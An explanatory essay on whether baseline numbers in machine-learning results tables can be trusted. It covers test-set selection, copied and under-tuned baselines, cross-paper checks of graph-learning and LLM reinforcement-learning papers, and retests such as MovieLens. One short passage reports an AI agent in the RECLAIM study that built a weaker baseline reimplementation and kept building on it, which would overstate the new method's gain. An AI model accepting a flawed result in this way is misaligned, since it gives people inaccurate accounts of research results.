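# Baseline comparison tables in machine-learning papers, and whether their numbers can be trusted without checking the code

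## How a results table is put together

Machine-learning researchers usually support a new method with a results table. Each row is a method, each column is typically a dataset, and each cell holds a score. The rows for earlier or simpler methods are the baselines, and the case for the new method depends on how much better its scores are than theirs. The researchers who propose the new method usually also choose, tune and run the baselines, and reviewers rarely run the code. A reader who has only the paper is therefore usually relying on those researchers for both sets of scores.

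### Benchmarks, splits and seeds

A benchmark is a shared test, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break into four parts: a learning problem (what the program has to predict), a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric that turns predictions into a score, and a public leaderboard. In their example, MNIST, the program has to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The metric is accuracy, the share of images it gets right, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

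That score is an estimate, from one finite test set, of how the model would do on fresh examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for relying on it: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one fixed source, and there must be enough of them. The standard error of an accuracy p on n examples is √(p(1−p)/n), so a method that gets 84% of 1,000 examples right has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Two methods tested on the same examples share some of that error, so the gap between them is less noisy than either score. Still, a half-point lead on a test that size is weak evidence that one method is better.

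Training sets a model's internal numbers, but researchers have to choose its hyperparameters themselves. These are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes at each step. Researchers usually try several values, keep the ones that score best on a validation set (data kept separate from the training and test sets), and only then compute the test score.

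Choosing settings by the test score instead inflates the result, and the inflation grows with the number of settings tried. Suppose all the settings are equally good and their test scores scatter independently around the true value with standard deviation s. On average, the better of two scores will be about 0.6s above the true value, and the best of 294 about 2.9s above it. Both counts come from one of the 71 studies audited in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), all from the literature around SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. The researchers in that study chose their own variant from 294 configurations and plain SMOTE from two. In 35 of the 71 studies, researchers chose the new method's configuration, or the amount of artificial data, by looking at results on the evaluation data. They tuned inside the training data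 or on separate datasets in only nine.

Thought experiments that treat a method's settings as independent overstate how much test-set selection raises accuracy, because the settings' scores tend to rise and fall together. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, reconstructed one paper's test-set selection for three ordinary models and found that it raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most.

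Scores also vary with the random seed, even when nothing else changes. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, which are the model's starting values and usually the order of the examples. Careful authors therefore train with several seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

### From a blank table to a bold number

The authors first pick the datasets and the metric. Readers can only partly see what they picked. In 43 of the SMOTE papers, Intharah and colleagues could check the list of datasets against the table comparing the new method with SMOTE. Of the 1,034 listed entries, 201 had no row in that table, and three papers accounted for 123 of these. The same name can also refer to datasets of different sizes. For example, "thyroid" has 7,200 examples in five papers and 720 in four.

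Which method wins can depend on the metric. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with leaving the data unchanged on 636 pairings of dataset and classifier. SMOTE won 83.5% of the pairings under G-mean, which combines the success rates on the rare and common classes, but 49.7% under ROC-AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks rare cases above common ones.

Authors also choose which competing methods to include. The median SMOTE study includes seven and names them, but a reader has to know the field to notice that one is missing. The share of studies with a row for no resampling fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. A method's name can also be ambiguous. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, which draws on 885 papers about learning from networks of linked items, Ritzert (2026) asks whether a "GCN", a standard model in that field, may include skip connections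 (shortcuts between layers) and still keep the name.

Then the authors need a score for every competitor and have to decide how hard to tune each one. Tuning can change the ranking, yet it is the step that papers describe least fully. The NeurIPS conference asks authors whether they specified their hyperparameters and how they chose them, but it accepts a justified "no". Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning in *Are We Learning Yet?* and found that authors often tune baselines less carefully than their own method, which inflates the apparent gain.

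Ritzert found standard deviations in 36.4% of graph-learning papers from 2017 and in roughly 80% since 2022, which makes averages over seeds a little easier to inspect, although the number of runs often appears only in an appendix. Averaging across datasets can also hide differences between them. A mean gain of one point might come from a small gain on every dataset or a large one on two.

Finally, the authors set the best number in each column in bold. Bold means only that no other number in the column is better, but readers tend to take it as "this method is better", which is a much larger claim. Of the 71 SMOTE studies, 42 put the best value in bold and only 24 gave standard deviations, so in most tables nobody can tell whether the bold number's lead is larger than the variation between runs. A stricter standard, proposed in *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026), requires authors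 who highlight a method as best to report the significance test behind it. Authors nearly always rank their own method best overall, as 68 of the 69 SMOTE studies that proposed a method did.

### Where a baseline's number comes from

Authors can fill a baseline's cell by copying a published number, running the original code, or writing and running their own implementation of the method. Each source can introduce different errors.

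Copied numbers come from researchers who knew their method and wanted it to do well, so nobody can accuse later researchers of weakening it. But the numbers may have been produced under different conditions, such as a different split, different input features or a different version of the data. A copied number can therefore be too high or too low for its new table, and readers may not know that it was copied. Podstawski compared a table for KCoT, a method that applies language models to graph data, with the table in an earlier paper on another method, LLaGA. All 32 baseline cells in the part he checked were identical. The KCoT paper states that it adopts LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the numbers came from the LLaGA paper.

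Running the original code on the new paper's data removes the mismatch of splits, provided every row uses the same data. The settings can still be a problem, because the code comes with hyperparameters that suited its original datasets and will run without an error on data for which they are poor. The result looks authoritative because it came from the official code, but the baseline may still be under-tuned, meaning that its settings are clearly worse than those a search as extensive as the new method's would have found.

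A reimplementation, meaning code for an existing method written by someone other than its authors, can also contain mistakes or lack details that the original paper never mentioned. Liao and colleagues note that such undocumented "tricks" can significantly affect performance. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, an agent wrote its own version of a paper's baseline, got 54.21% where the paper had 61.4%, and kept building on that version. The paper's new method scored 65.9%, which was 4.5 points above the published baseline but would have been 11.7 points above the agent's.

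Human authors are also tempted to accept a rival method's disappointing score without looking for a bug, even though they would look for one if their own method scored poorly.

### What the comparison is meant to test

The rows in a results section serve different purposes. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of comparison that a new deep-learning method needs.

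In an ablation, the authors remove a component of their own method and measure how much performance drops. This tests whether the component helps the method, but not whether the method beats any others. Ablations can also be unfair if the authors tune the full version and then reuse its settings for the version without the component.

A comparison with a simple baseline tests whether a simpler kind of model would have done as well. An even simpler baseline is what Ellington and colleagues call a trivial predictor, such as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Such a rule can do as well as a trained model. On the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, always choosing the majority class gave 97.68% accuracy, while a decision tree reached about 97%.

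A state-of-the-art comparison sets the method against the best existing models of similar complexity. Headline claims are usually based on this comparison. Even when it is sound, it can mislead readers about whether the complexity is needed, if a simple model that nobody ran would have performed as well as the models in the table.

### An invented table

Suppose a paper introduces Birch, a method that identifies tree species from photographs of leaves, and compares it with an older method, Alder. Everything in the table below is invented. Scores shown with a standard deviation are means over five random seeds.

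| Method | Where the number comes from | Accuracy (%) | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Copied from the original Alder paper | 81.9 | Not stated |
| Alder | Original Alder code, run on Birch's data split | 83.1 ± 0.9 | 1 |
| Alder | Reimplementation by Birch's authors, same split | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 1 |
| Birch | New method, same split | **84.0 ± 0.8** | 40 |

A published table would normally contain only one of the Alder rows. Compared with the reimplementation, Birch gains 4.6 points and removes 22% of Alder's errors. Compared with the copied number, it gains 2.1 points. Compared with the original code, it gains 0.9 points and removes about 5% of the errors, a gap small enough that it could be luck. That gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, √(0.9²/5 + 0.8²/5) ≈ 0.54. By Welch's t-test, a standard test for the difference between two means, equally good methods would produce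 a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The gap with the reimplementation is about 9 times its standard error.

The 83.1 from the original code is the best evidence of Alder's performance among the three results. The reimplementation scored 3.7 points lower on the same split, so it probably fails to reproduce some detail of the original. The copied 81.9 is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a harder split or a single unlucky run. Even the 83.1 is not a fair test of Alder, because Birch had 40 settings to choose from and Alder had one. If a search of the same size raised Alder's score by one point, Alder would overtake Birch.

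### Whether the number comes out, and whether the comparison is fair

Two questions about such a table are easy to confuse. The first is whether the code produces the printed numbers. The second is whether the comparison is fair, meaning that each method had a comparable chance to do well. Here, a rerun means executing a paper's released code to check its numbers, and a reproduction means obtaining the claimed result again by any route, with or without that code. Usage varies, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "reproducibility" only for a different team getting the same results from the original code and data.

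A table's numbers can be reproducible even if its comparison is unfair. Every Alder and Birch number with code behind it could be reproduced exactly, and the 4.6-point gain would still be an artefact of a bad reimplementation. Some reproduction studies do not test the baselines at all. *ReproBridge* (2026) covers 1,463 measurements from the main tables of 36 papers at ICML, another large conference, and counts only scores for each paper's own method. Of these, 1,029, or 70.3%, had numerically compatible results, which is evidence about the new methods' rows but not about the baseline rows. A rerun can also fail because of unavailable hardware or a missing file, even when the original comparison was fair.

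A comparison can also be unfair when a new method is tested with an added component that the baseline lacks. Von Bargen and colleagues describe a case from physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to solve the equations of physics. One paper proposed a new rule for choosing where in the problem to check the network's errors, and paired it with a scheme for balancing the parts of the training objective. It did not test the older rule, RAD, with that scheme. A rerun could confirm every number in the paper without showing whether the new rule or the balancing scheme produced the gain.

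## Comparing the numbers that different papers give for the same method

Readers who cannot run any code can still compare a baseline's numbers across papers. The popular methods in a field appear in dozens of papers, often on the same datasets. If one paper reports 79% for a method and three earlier papers reported 83% on the same dataset, the gap may come from the tuning, the data split or a bug. Looking up one method takes minutes. Checking every cell of every table in a field would take a person far too long, but language models can now read the tables instead.

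### Low baselines in 885 graph-learning papers

Ritzert used a language model to extract the scores from the source files of the 885 peer-reviewed papers. The extraction skipped ablations and non-standard settings, such as training on only a few examples, and had yielded 27,723 results on 111 datasets by 15 October 2026. For each result, Ritzert checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset.

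In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result had a better score already in print. Of the individual results, 16.8% did, or 24.8% if scores published later also count. The 16.8% figure is the better guide for a reader looking at a single cell. The per-paper share is higher because one such result is enough to count the whole paper. If each result had an independent 16.8% chance of having a better score already in print, a paper with six comparable results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one.

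The rates are lower for OGB, a collection of graph datasets whose maintainers update its leaderboard by hand, and for LRGB, a fairly recent benchmark. Ritzert's explanation for OGB is that authors can easily look up the best known scores. That is plausible, but papers also have fewer ways to differ when they all use the same split and metric. Low baselines are still common on some datasets, appearing in 37% of the tables for Peptides-struct, which is part of LRGB, and in 45% of those for Amazon-ratings.

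A significantly better score can still be better by very little, so Ritzert also measured how much each shortfall matters:

severity = |paper − corpus| / |paper − best|

Here "paper" is the score that the paper gives a method, "corpus" is the best score that any paper in the collection gives the same method, and "best" is the highest score for any method on that dataset. In the invented example, suppose Birch reports 79.4 for Alder, from its own reimplementation, when Alder had already reported 81.9. If Birch's 84.0 is the best score on record, the severity is |79.4 − 81.9| / |79.4 − 84.0| = 2.5 / 4.6 ≈ 0.54. Replacing 79.4 with 81.9 would therefore close 54% of the gap between Alder's score and the best one.

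The severity was at least one half in 38.5% of the cases. This share ranged from 26.2% on citation datasets to 75.0% on LRGB, where many cases had a severity of exactly 1, meaning that the supposedly weak baseline is the best method on record. Ritzert traces the LRGB cases to Peptides-struct, where a plain GCN has the top score, although the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a much lower score for it.

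Severity is a ratio, so it can be high even when the shortfall is tiny. If a baseline is printed at 83.6 but reported at 83.8 elsewhere, and the best score is 84.0, the severity is 0.5 although the shortfall is only 0.2 points. The 38.5% therefore measures how often a correction would substantially change a baseline's gap to the best score, not how many points were missing.

### How far to trust these percentages

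Ritzert's method makes low baselines look more common than they are, mainly because it compares each score with the best of all the earlier ones and does not correct for multiple comparisons. Suppose 20 papers have run a baseline equally well, so that their scores differ only by luck, and a new paper runs it just as well. A two-sided test at the 5% level that compared the new score with one of the 20, chosen in advance, would wrongly call the older score better 2.5% of the time. If it compared the new score with the highest of the 20, it would do so about 21% of the time, assuming normal noise of a known size. A standard baseline on a standard dataset can easily have 20 published scores, so for such baselines luck alone could produce a rate like the one Ritzert found. The effect is much smaller with only two or three earlier scores.

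Missing standard deviations also inflate the count of significant differences. When both papers report a standard deviation, Ritzert applies Welch's t-test. When only one does, he treats the other paper's score as exact and checks whether it falls outside the first paper's 95% confidence interval. When neither does, he counts any difference as significant, even one between 81.2 and 81.3.

Other features of the analysis can hide real differences. Testing a difference between two means requires the number of runs behind each, and Ritzert assumes four where a paper doesn't give it. If the paper used ten, the standard error comes out 1.6 times as large as it should be, which hides some real differences. If it used three, the standard error is 13% too small, which matters less. The extraction also misses results. In ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, it found only 63.9% of the results it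 should have, though 99.2% of those it extracted were right. If a baseline's best score is among the missing results, the analysis can't use it to show that another paper reports a low score for that baseline.

The hardest problem is deciding which results are comparable. Ritzert groups methods by name, so "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" all count as GCN. He rejects results that use the wrong metric or look like outliers, but acknowledges that incompatible results may still end up on the same leaderboard and that even people find compatibility hard to judge. A low score for GCN may be a good score for a plainer version of GCN or for a harder split. So 16.8% is a reasonable estimate of how often a better number exists under the same name, but the share of baselines that authors ran badly could be well below that.

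### Copied scores

Agreement between papers can also mislead. A reader may take the same baseline score in five papers as five confirmations, when four of the papers copied it from the fifth. The 32 identical cells that Podstawski found in the KCoT and LLaGA tables are one set of measurements printed twice. Copying also affects Ritzert's count, because a low score that three later papers copy can appear there as four low results.

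*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined the evaluations in 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. It found that recent papers tended to copy scores from previous work and claim superiority over them without confirming that both systems had used the same training, validation and test data, or that the scores were comparable. Most of these were BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one and change with details such as how the software splits text into words. Over the same decade, more and more papers relied on differences in BLEU alone, with no significance test or human judgement. A one-point lead over a copied score could therefore come from the translation system, the data or the scoring script, and readers could not tell which from the paper.

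Copying scores is still common in the reports that accompany new language models. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) drew a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of these, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the competitors under a single setup. One of the eight, the report *Mistral 7B*, put every model it compared through the same in-house evaluation code. Researchers cannot rerun a competitor that its owners have not released.

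Language models did the coding for this review, and no human has yet checked it. Two models read each report independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well on a group of items that included copying and rerunning (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 to 0.88). The counts could shift somewhat, though probably not enough to show that rerunning is the norm. The sample also leaves out models whose documentation links to no paper, and those are presumably no better.

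In some fields, papers use the same baseline but test it under different protocols. Intharah and colleagues collected 1,511 published comparisons between SMOTE and other methods. Leaving out ties, new methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons in the papers that introduced them. The researchers did not combine the scores into a ranking, because each paper had used its own protocol. For the same reason, a reader can rarely use other papers to tell whether one paper's score for SMOTE is too low. When a paper lists a dataset but gives no score for it, the reader has nothing to compare. The 79.0% also comes from an influential minority of the literature. Intharah and colleagues chose their 76 papers largely for their impact, and those papers include only 52 of the 3,097 relevant records in their wider search.

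### Low starting scores in reinforcement learning

In 2025, several surprising results about reinforcement learning in language models prompted the same kind of check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program rewards some of the attempts, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The main baseline is the same model before this training. If its reported score is too low, the reported gain is too large by the same amount, unless the final score is also too low.

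Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind in the post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the scores each paper reported for its models before training with scores already published for the same models, without rerunning any models themselves. Some of the published scores came from the developers of Qwen, the family of models that most of this research used. Others came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated many models with one setup. Chandak and colleagues concluded that in most of the seven papers it was unclear how much the training had improved the model. In several, the trained model scored lower than the published result for the model it started from.

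The most striking of the seven came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. They reported a score of 49.4% before training, 14.9 points lower than the 64.3% Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured.

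Another of the seven has a gap of similar size. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the dispute in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured a starting score of 51.7%, which is 15.7 points higher, although their three runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

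Such a check can easily go wrong if the reference score comes from a different test setup. The 64.3% is a good match for Shao's 49.4% because it is for MATH-500 and a prompt without examples. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives the 7B model 55.4%, which would make Shao's figure look only six points low, but that score is for the full MATH benchmark, of which MATH-500 is a subset, and the developers had put worked examples in the prompt. The criticised paper provides some independent support for the 64.3%, which is useful because Prabhu, one of the critics, co-wrote the study that reported it.

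### Why the starting scores were low

Chandak and colleagues could only guess at the causes from the settings that each paper described. In general, they suspected prompts in the wrong format, code that failed to find the answer in the model's output, limits on output length, and poor sampling temperatures, which set how randomly the model chooses each next word. The summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes mentions temperature for three of the seven papers, with values of 0 or 0.1. For a fourth, the suspected cause is an answer format that the untrained model could not follow.

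The closest thing to a reply from Shao and colleagues is an appendix to their paper, in which they tested the untrained 7B model on MATH-500 with five prompts. Its accuracy was 49.4% with the default prompt from Qwen's developers, 55.8% with a prompt that only announced a maths problem, 63.2% with a prompt from another research project, and 68.8%, the highest score, with meaningless placeholder Latin. With the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues had used, it scored 61.6%. Changing only the prompt therefore closed 12.2 points of the 14.9-point gap, which supports the higher reference score.

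These results count against a crude mistake by the authors, who had used the developers' default. But they also confirm that the starting score was low, because several ordinary prompts would have raised it by more than ten points without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied the full paper, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that different papers can report different baselines for the same model because of its sensitivity to prompts. They maintained that their results held across prompts.

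Answer formatting does not seem to explain much of the gap. The scoring code could read 78.9% of the model's answers with the default prompt and only 72.1% with the prompt announcing a maths problem, yet accuracy was higher with the second prompt. In the single-problem paper, a second language model judged whether each response contained the right answer, whatever its format, and its verdicts were very close to those of the scoring code. However, the models in that paper often got stuck repeating themselves, in up to about 40% of responses from the 1.5B model and 20% from the 7B model. Training that stopped the repetition could raise the score considerably without teaching any mathematics.

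### Whether the training still helped

One way to estimate the true gains is to keep each trained model's score and replace the starting score. Researchers at the chip company Graphcore approximated this in *Spurious Rewards*, their short review of the paper, by subtracting 15 points from each gain. The table below makes the replacement using the exact figures from the June 2025 version of the paper.

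| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Score after training (%) | Gain over a start of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

By this calculation, rewarding the format achieved nothing, and random rewards achieved less than a third of what the paper reported. But the last column compares scores from two different evaluation setups. The setup that gave the untrained model 15 extra points might have given the trained models 15 extra points too, in which case the original gains were right. Or the training may have mostly taught the model to do what a better prompt would have made it do anyway, in which case even the last column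 overstates the gains. Published tables can't settle this; someone has to run the trained and untrained models through the same setup. This is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and the individual outputs behind their scores.

Chandak and colleagues also argue that training meant to improve reasoning should raise a model's score more than adding examples to the prompt does, since adding examples takes almost no effort. They concede that it is not fully fair to compare a trained model without examples to an untrained model with them, but this argument does not depend on the setups matching exactly. Their standard is reasonable for a claim about reasoning, but less relevant to the narrower claim that random rewards change a model's score at all.

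Shao and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they repeated the training with each of their five prompts. Models trained with the default prompt, the maths-problem prompt and the other project's prompt started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, but ended up at similar accuracies. A better prompt raised the starting accuracy much more than the final accuracy. If the final accuracy stays near 78.5%, measuring from 63.2% instead of 49.4% reduces the gain from rewarding correct answers from 29 points to about 15. This is close to the table's estimate and suggests that the critics were right about the size of the exaggeration.

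It also suggests that some of the gain was real. Hochlehnert and colleagues had already tested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. In the setup where the original model scored 64.3%, these scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. So reinforcement learning can add 12 to 15 points to this model even against a properly measured baseline, though these results are only weak evidence about random rewards.

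In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still report gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. They now attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They argue that clipping can strengthen habits the model already has. Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word or nearly so when given the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. A third group of researchers disputes the clipping explanation and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

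## Retesting baselines with equal tuning and repeated runs

Published scores can show that a baseline did better elsewhere. Finding out how it would have done in the new paper's setup with more careful tuning requires retesting both methods. A fair retest puts equal effort into tuning each method and repeats the runs often enough to tell a real difference from luck. In the retests described below, much or all of the claimed gain disappeared. However, researchers mostly retest claims they already doubt, so these cases show how comparisons fail but not how often they do.

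### How extra tuning creates a lead

Suppose two methods are equally good: over all reasonable settings, the scores of both follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries n settings and keeps the best one will score above the mean, on average by

m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability.

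| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, in points above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

If the researcher tries 100 settings for the new method and five for the baseline, the table will show the new method about 1.35 points ahead, although neither method is better. Most of this gap comes from trying too few settings for the baseline. Going from one setting to five raises a method's best score by 1.16 points, while going from 50 to 100 raises it by only 0.26.

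In the invented leaf-photograph table, Birch was tried with 40 settings and Alder with one. If each method's scores varied across settings with a standard deviation of only half a point, and Alder's setting was typical, the search alone would give Birch an expected lead of 1.1 points, which is more than its 0.9-point lead over Alder's original code.

Real scores are not exactly normally distributed. Accuracy has a ceiling, so the gain from further search usually flattens sooner than in the table. The gain also grows with the spread of scores, so tuning helps a method more if it is sensitive to its settings.

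### Lucky runs

The gain from trying more settings is real in that anyone who uses the new method with the chosen settings will get the higher score. But the gain comes from the search, so it is a mistake to credit it to the method.

Picking the luckiest seed is different. If a researcher ran a single setting with 100 seeds and reported the best score, the arithmetic would be the same, but the gain would disappear when someone retrained the method with a new seed.

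Usually each setting gets one run, so its score depends partly on quality and partly on luck. Let a be the standard deviation due to real differences between settings and b the standard deviation due to luck. If both are normal, a share a²/(a² + b²) of the winner's advantage remains, on average, when the winning setting is run again. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the total standard deviation is again 1 point. The best of 100 settings then scores 2.51 points above the average setting, and 1.61 points of that advantage remain on fresh runs. Its lead over a best-of-five baseline shrinks from 1.35 to 0.86 points. Repeating the winning runs therefore removes only the part of an unfair lead that is due to luck.

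The same problem arises when researchers search for good prompts for a language model, because they reuse the benchmark's questions to choose among candidates. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things a reported score could mean: how well the winning prompt did on the questions used to find it, and how well a new user would do on new questions after running the same search with the same budget, which is what most readers want to know. They call the gap between the two the winner's curse. To address it, they start with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a fresh pool of questions, then split the pool many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, this sometimes changed whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default.

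### Expected-best-score curves

A single number in a table hides how much searching went into it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed printing a curve instead: the best validation score a researcher should expect after trying one setting, two settings, and so on. The curve costs nothing extra to make, because the authors already have the scores from their own search. If they drew their settings at random, the estimate for a budget of n is

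E[best of n] ≈ Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of observed scores at or below v, or strictly below it.

Suppose five runs scored 70, 74, 76, 77 and 78. The formula gives 75 for n = 1, which is their mean, 76.5 for n = 2, and 77.6 for n = 5. The last figure is below the best observed score because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. For n = 2, the alternative averages the better score over the ten pairs of different runs, which gives 76.9 instead of 76.5. An error of this size matters only when two curves are close together.

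Dodge and colleagues found that the better-scoring model often depended on the tuning budget. They compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a convolutional neural network on sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten settings, and the network was ahead after that. The best scores were close, at 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. One run took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression and 39 seconds on a graphics card for the network, so logistic regression would have stayed ahead for much longer if both had been given equal time instead of equal trials.

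Dodge and colleagues also revisited a published finding about ELMo, an early system for turning words into numbers that depend on context. Earlier researchers had concluded, without mentioning a computing budget, that keeping ELMo fixed worked better than training it further on each task. Dodge and colleagues got the same result for budgets between about six hours and a day of computing. With ten days, further training worked better, and with less than two hours, it was better not to use ELMo at all.

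The curves can also be used to estimate how much tuning a published score needed. For SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the dataset's creators had compared their own model, DGEM, with three baselines. Dodge and colleagues had to try about 20 hyperparameter settings before DGEM's expected score reached the published one, but only two for the simplest baseline. With more tuning, every model scored well above its published result, and which model ranked first depended on the amount of tuning. These estimates suggest that the original models were tuned unequally, but they can't confirm it, because they depend on the ranges searched. Dodge and colleagues had to choose those ranges themselves because the SciTail paper did not give them.

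### Five years of weak baselines on MovieLens

A well-documented case of a field misjudging its baselines comes from recommender systems. MovieLens 10M is a public collection of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random tenth of the ratings, predict them, and report the root mean square error, where lower is better. A standard baseline is matrix factorization, which gives every user and every film a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

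Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reviewed about five years of published results on this benchmark. New methods had reduced the error from 0.7815 to 0.7634, and all of them did far better than the matrix factorization baselines. Rendle and colleagues then set up those baselines themselves.

| Method | Error published by authors of newer methods | Error after careful setup |
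|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, trained by gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803, under two names | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA, the best of the new methods | 0.7634 | Not retested |

The Bayesian version, supposedly among the worst methods, matched the best published result, since a difference of 0.0001 is a tie. When Rendle and colleagues added information that had proved useful a decade earlier, such as the date of each rating and which films each user had rated, the error fell to 0.7485. This second comparison is less fair because the model was told which films each user had rated in the hidden tenth, though not the ratings. The tie at 0.7633 does not depend on that information, and the researchers report that leaving it out made results only slightly worse.

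The published numbers contained warning signs. The methods listed at 0.8256 and 0.803 are essentially the same method under two names, so the gap between them could only come from how people had run them. The Bayesian version had also been the strongest form of matrix factorization in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009.

These papers had followed the usual advice. Many reported standard deviations, and their differences were statistically significant. But a standard deviation measures how much the score varies within one setup. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, while a better setup improved the baseline's score by 0.056, about 140 times as much. The data and protocol were public and simple, and implementations of the baselines were easy to get, but rerunning a badly configured baseline only reproduces its bad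 score.

The papers had typically searched over hyperparameters too. Rendle and colleagues suspect that the searches covered the wrong ranges, or left out choices not usually thought of as hyperparameters, such as centring the data, shuffling it, or how to initialise the model. Their own search for the gradient-descent version covered only eight combinations, four values of one setting and two of another, and they chose the best using data held out from the training set. They used ranges that had worked in the Netflix Prize. Knowing where to search mattered more here than the number of settings tried, so an equal number of trials would not necessarily have produced a strong baseline.

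The Netflix Prize shows how long that knowledge can take to build up. On the contest's public test set, the error of plain matrix factorization fell from 0.9094 in a 2007 workshop paper to 0.8985 in later work, with no change to the basic model. That improvement is slightly larger than the one the leading teams made between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes with all their methods combined. Contestants had a reason to keep improving an old method because any reduction in error counted, whereas an academic who does the same has little to publish.

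Rendle and colleagues did not retune the newer methods, which they acknowledge might also improve. They refuted the claim that these methods had beaten matrix factorization, but they did not show that matrix factorization is as good as the newer methods when those are well tuned.

### Graph networks and optimizers

A similar retest explains the odd result on Peptides-struct, where a plain GCN has the best score in Ritzert's collection. The dataset belongs to LRGB, a benchmark built to test whether a network can use information from distant parts of a graph. In the original LRGB results, graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other, were far ahead of simpler networks such as GCN. Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, tuned the simpler networks and found that the gap vanished on several of the datasets. On Peptides-struct, GCN's error fell from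 0.350 to 0.246, just below the 0.251 they measured for GraphGPS, a leading graph transformer. Much of the improvement came from deepening the final stage, which turns the network's output into a prediction. That stage has nothing to do with long-range information, so the original comparison wasn't measuring what the benchmark was built to test.

Retesting shrank the gains claimed for newer optimizers but did not eliminate them. An optimizer is the rule that turns each training error into a change in the model's internal numbers. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, and inventors of newer optimizers had claimed to reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimizers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as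 a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest, which saves about 9% of the training instead of the half that a factor of 2 would save. They also found that changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe for a small model made it up to twice as fast, so an untuned baseline could account for all of even the largest claimed speedups.

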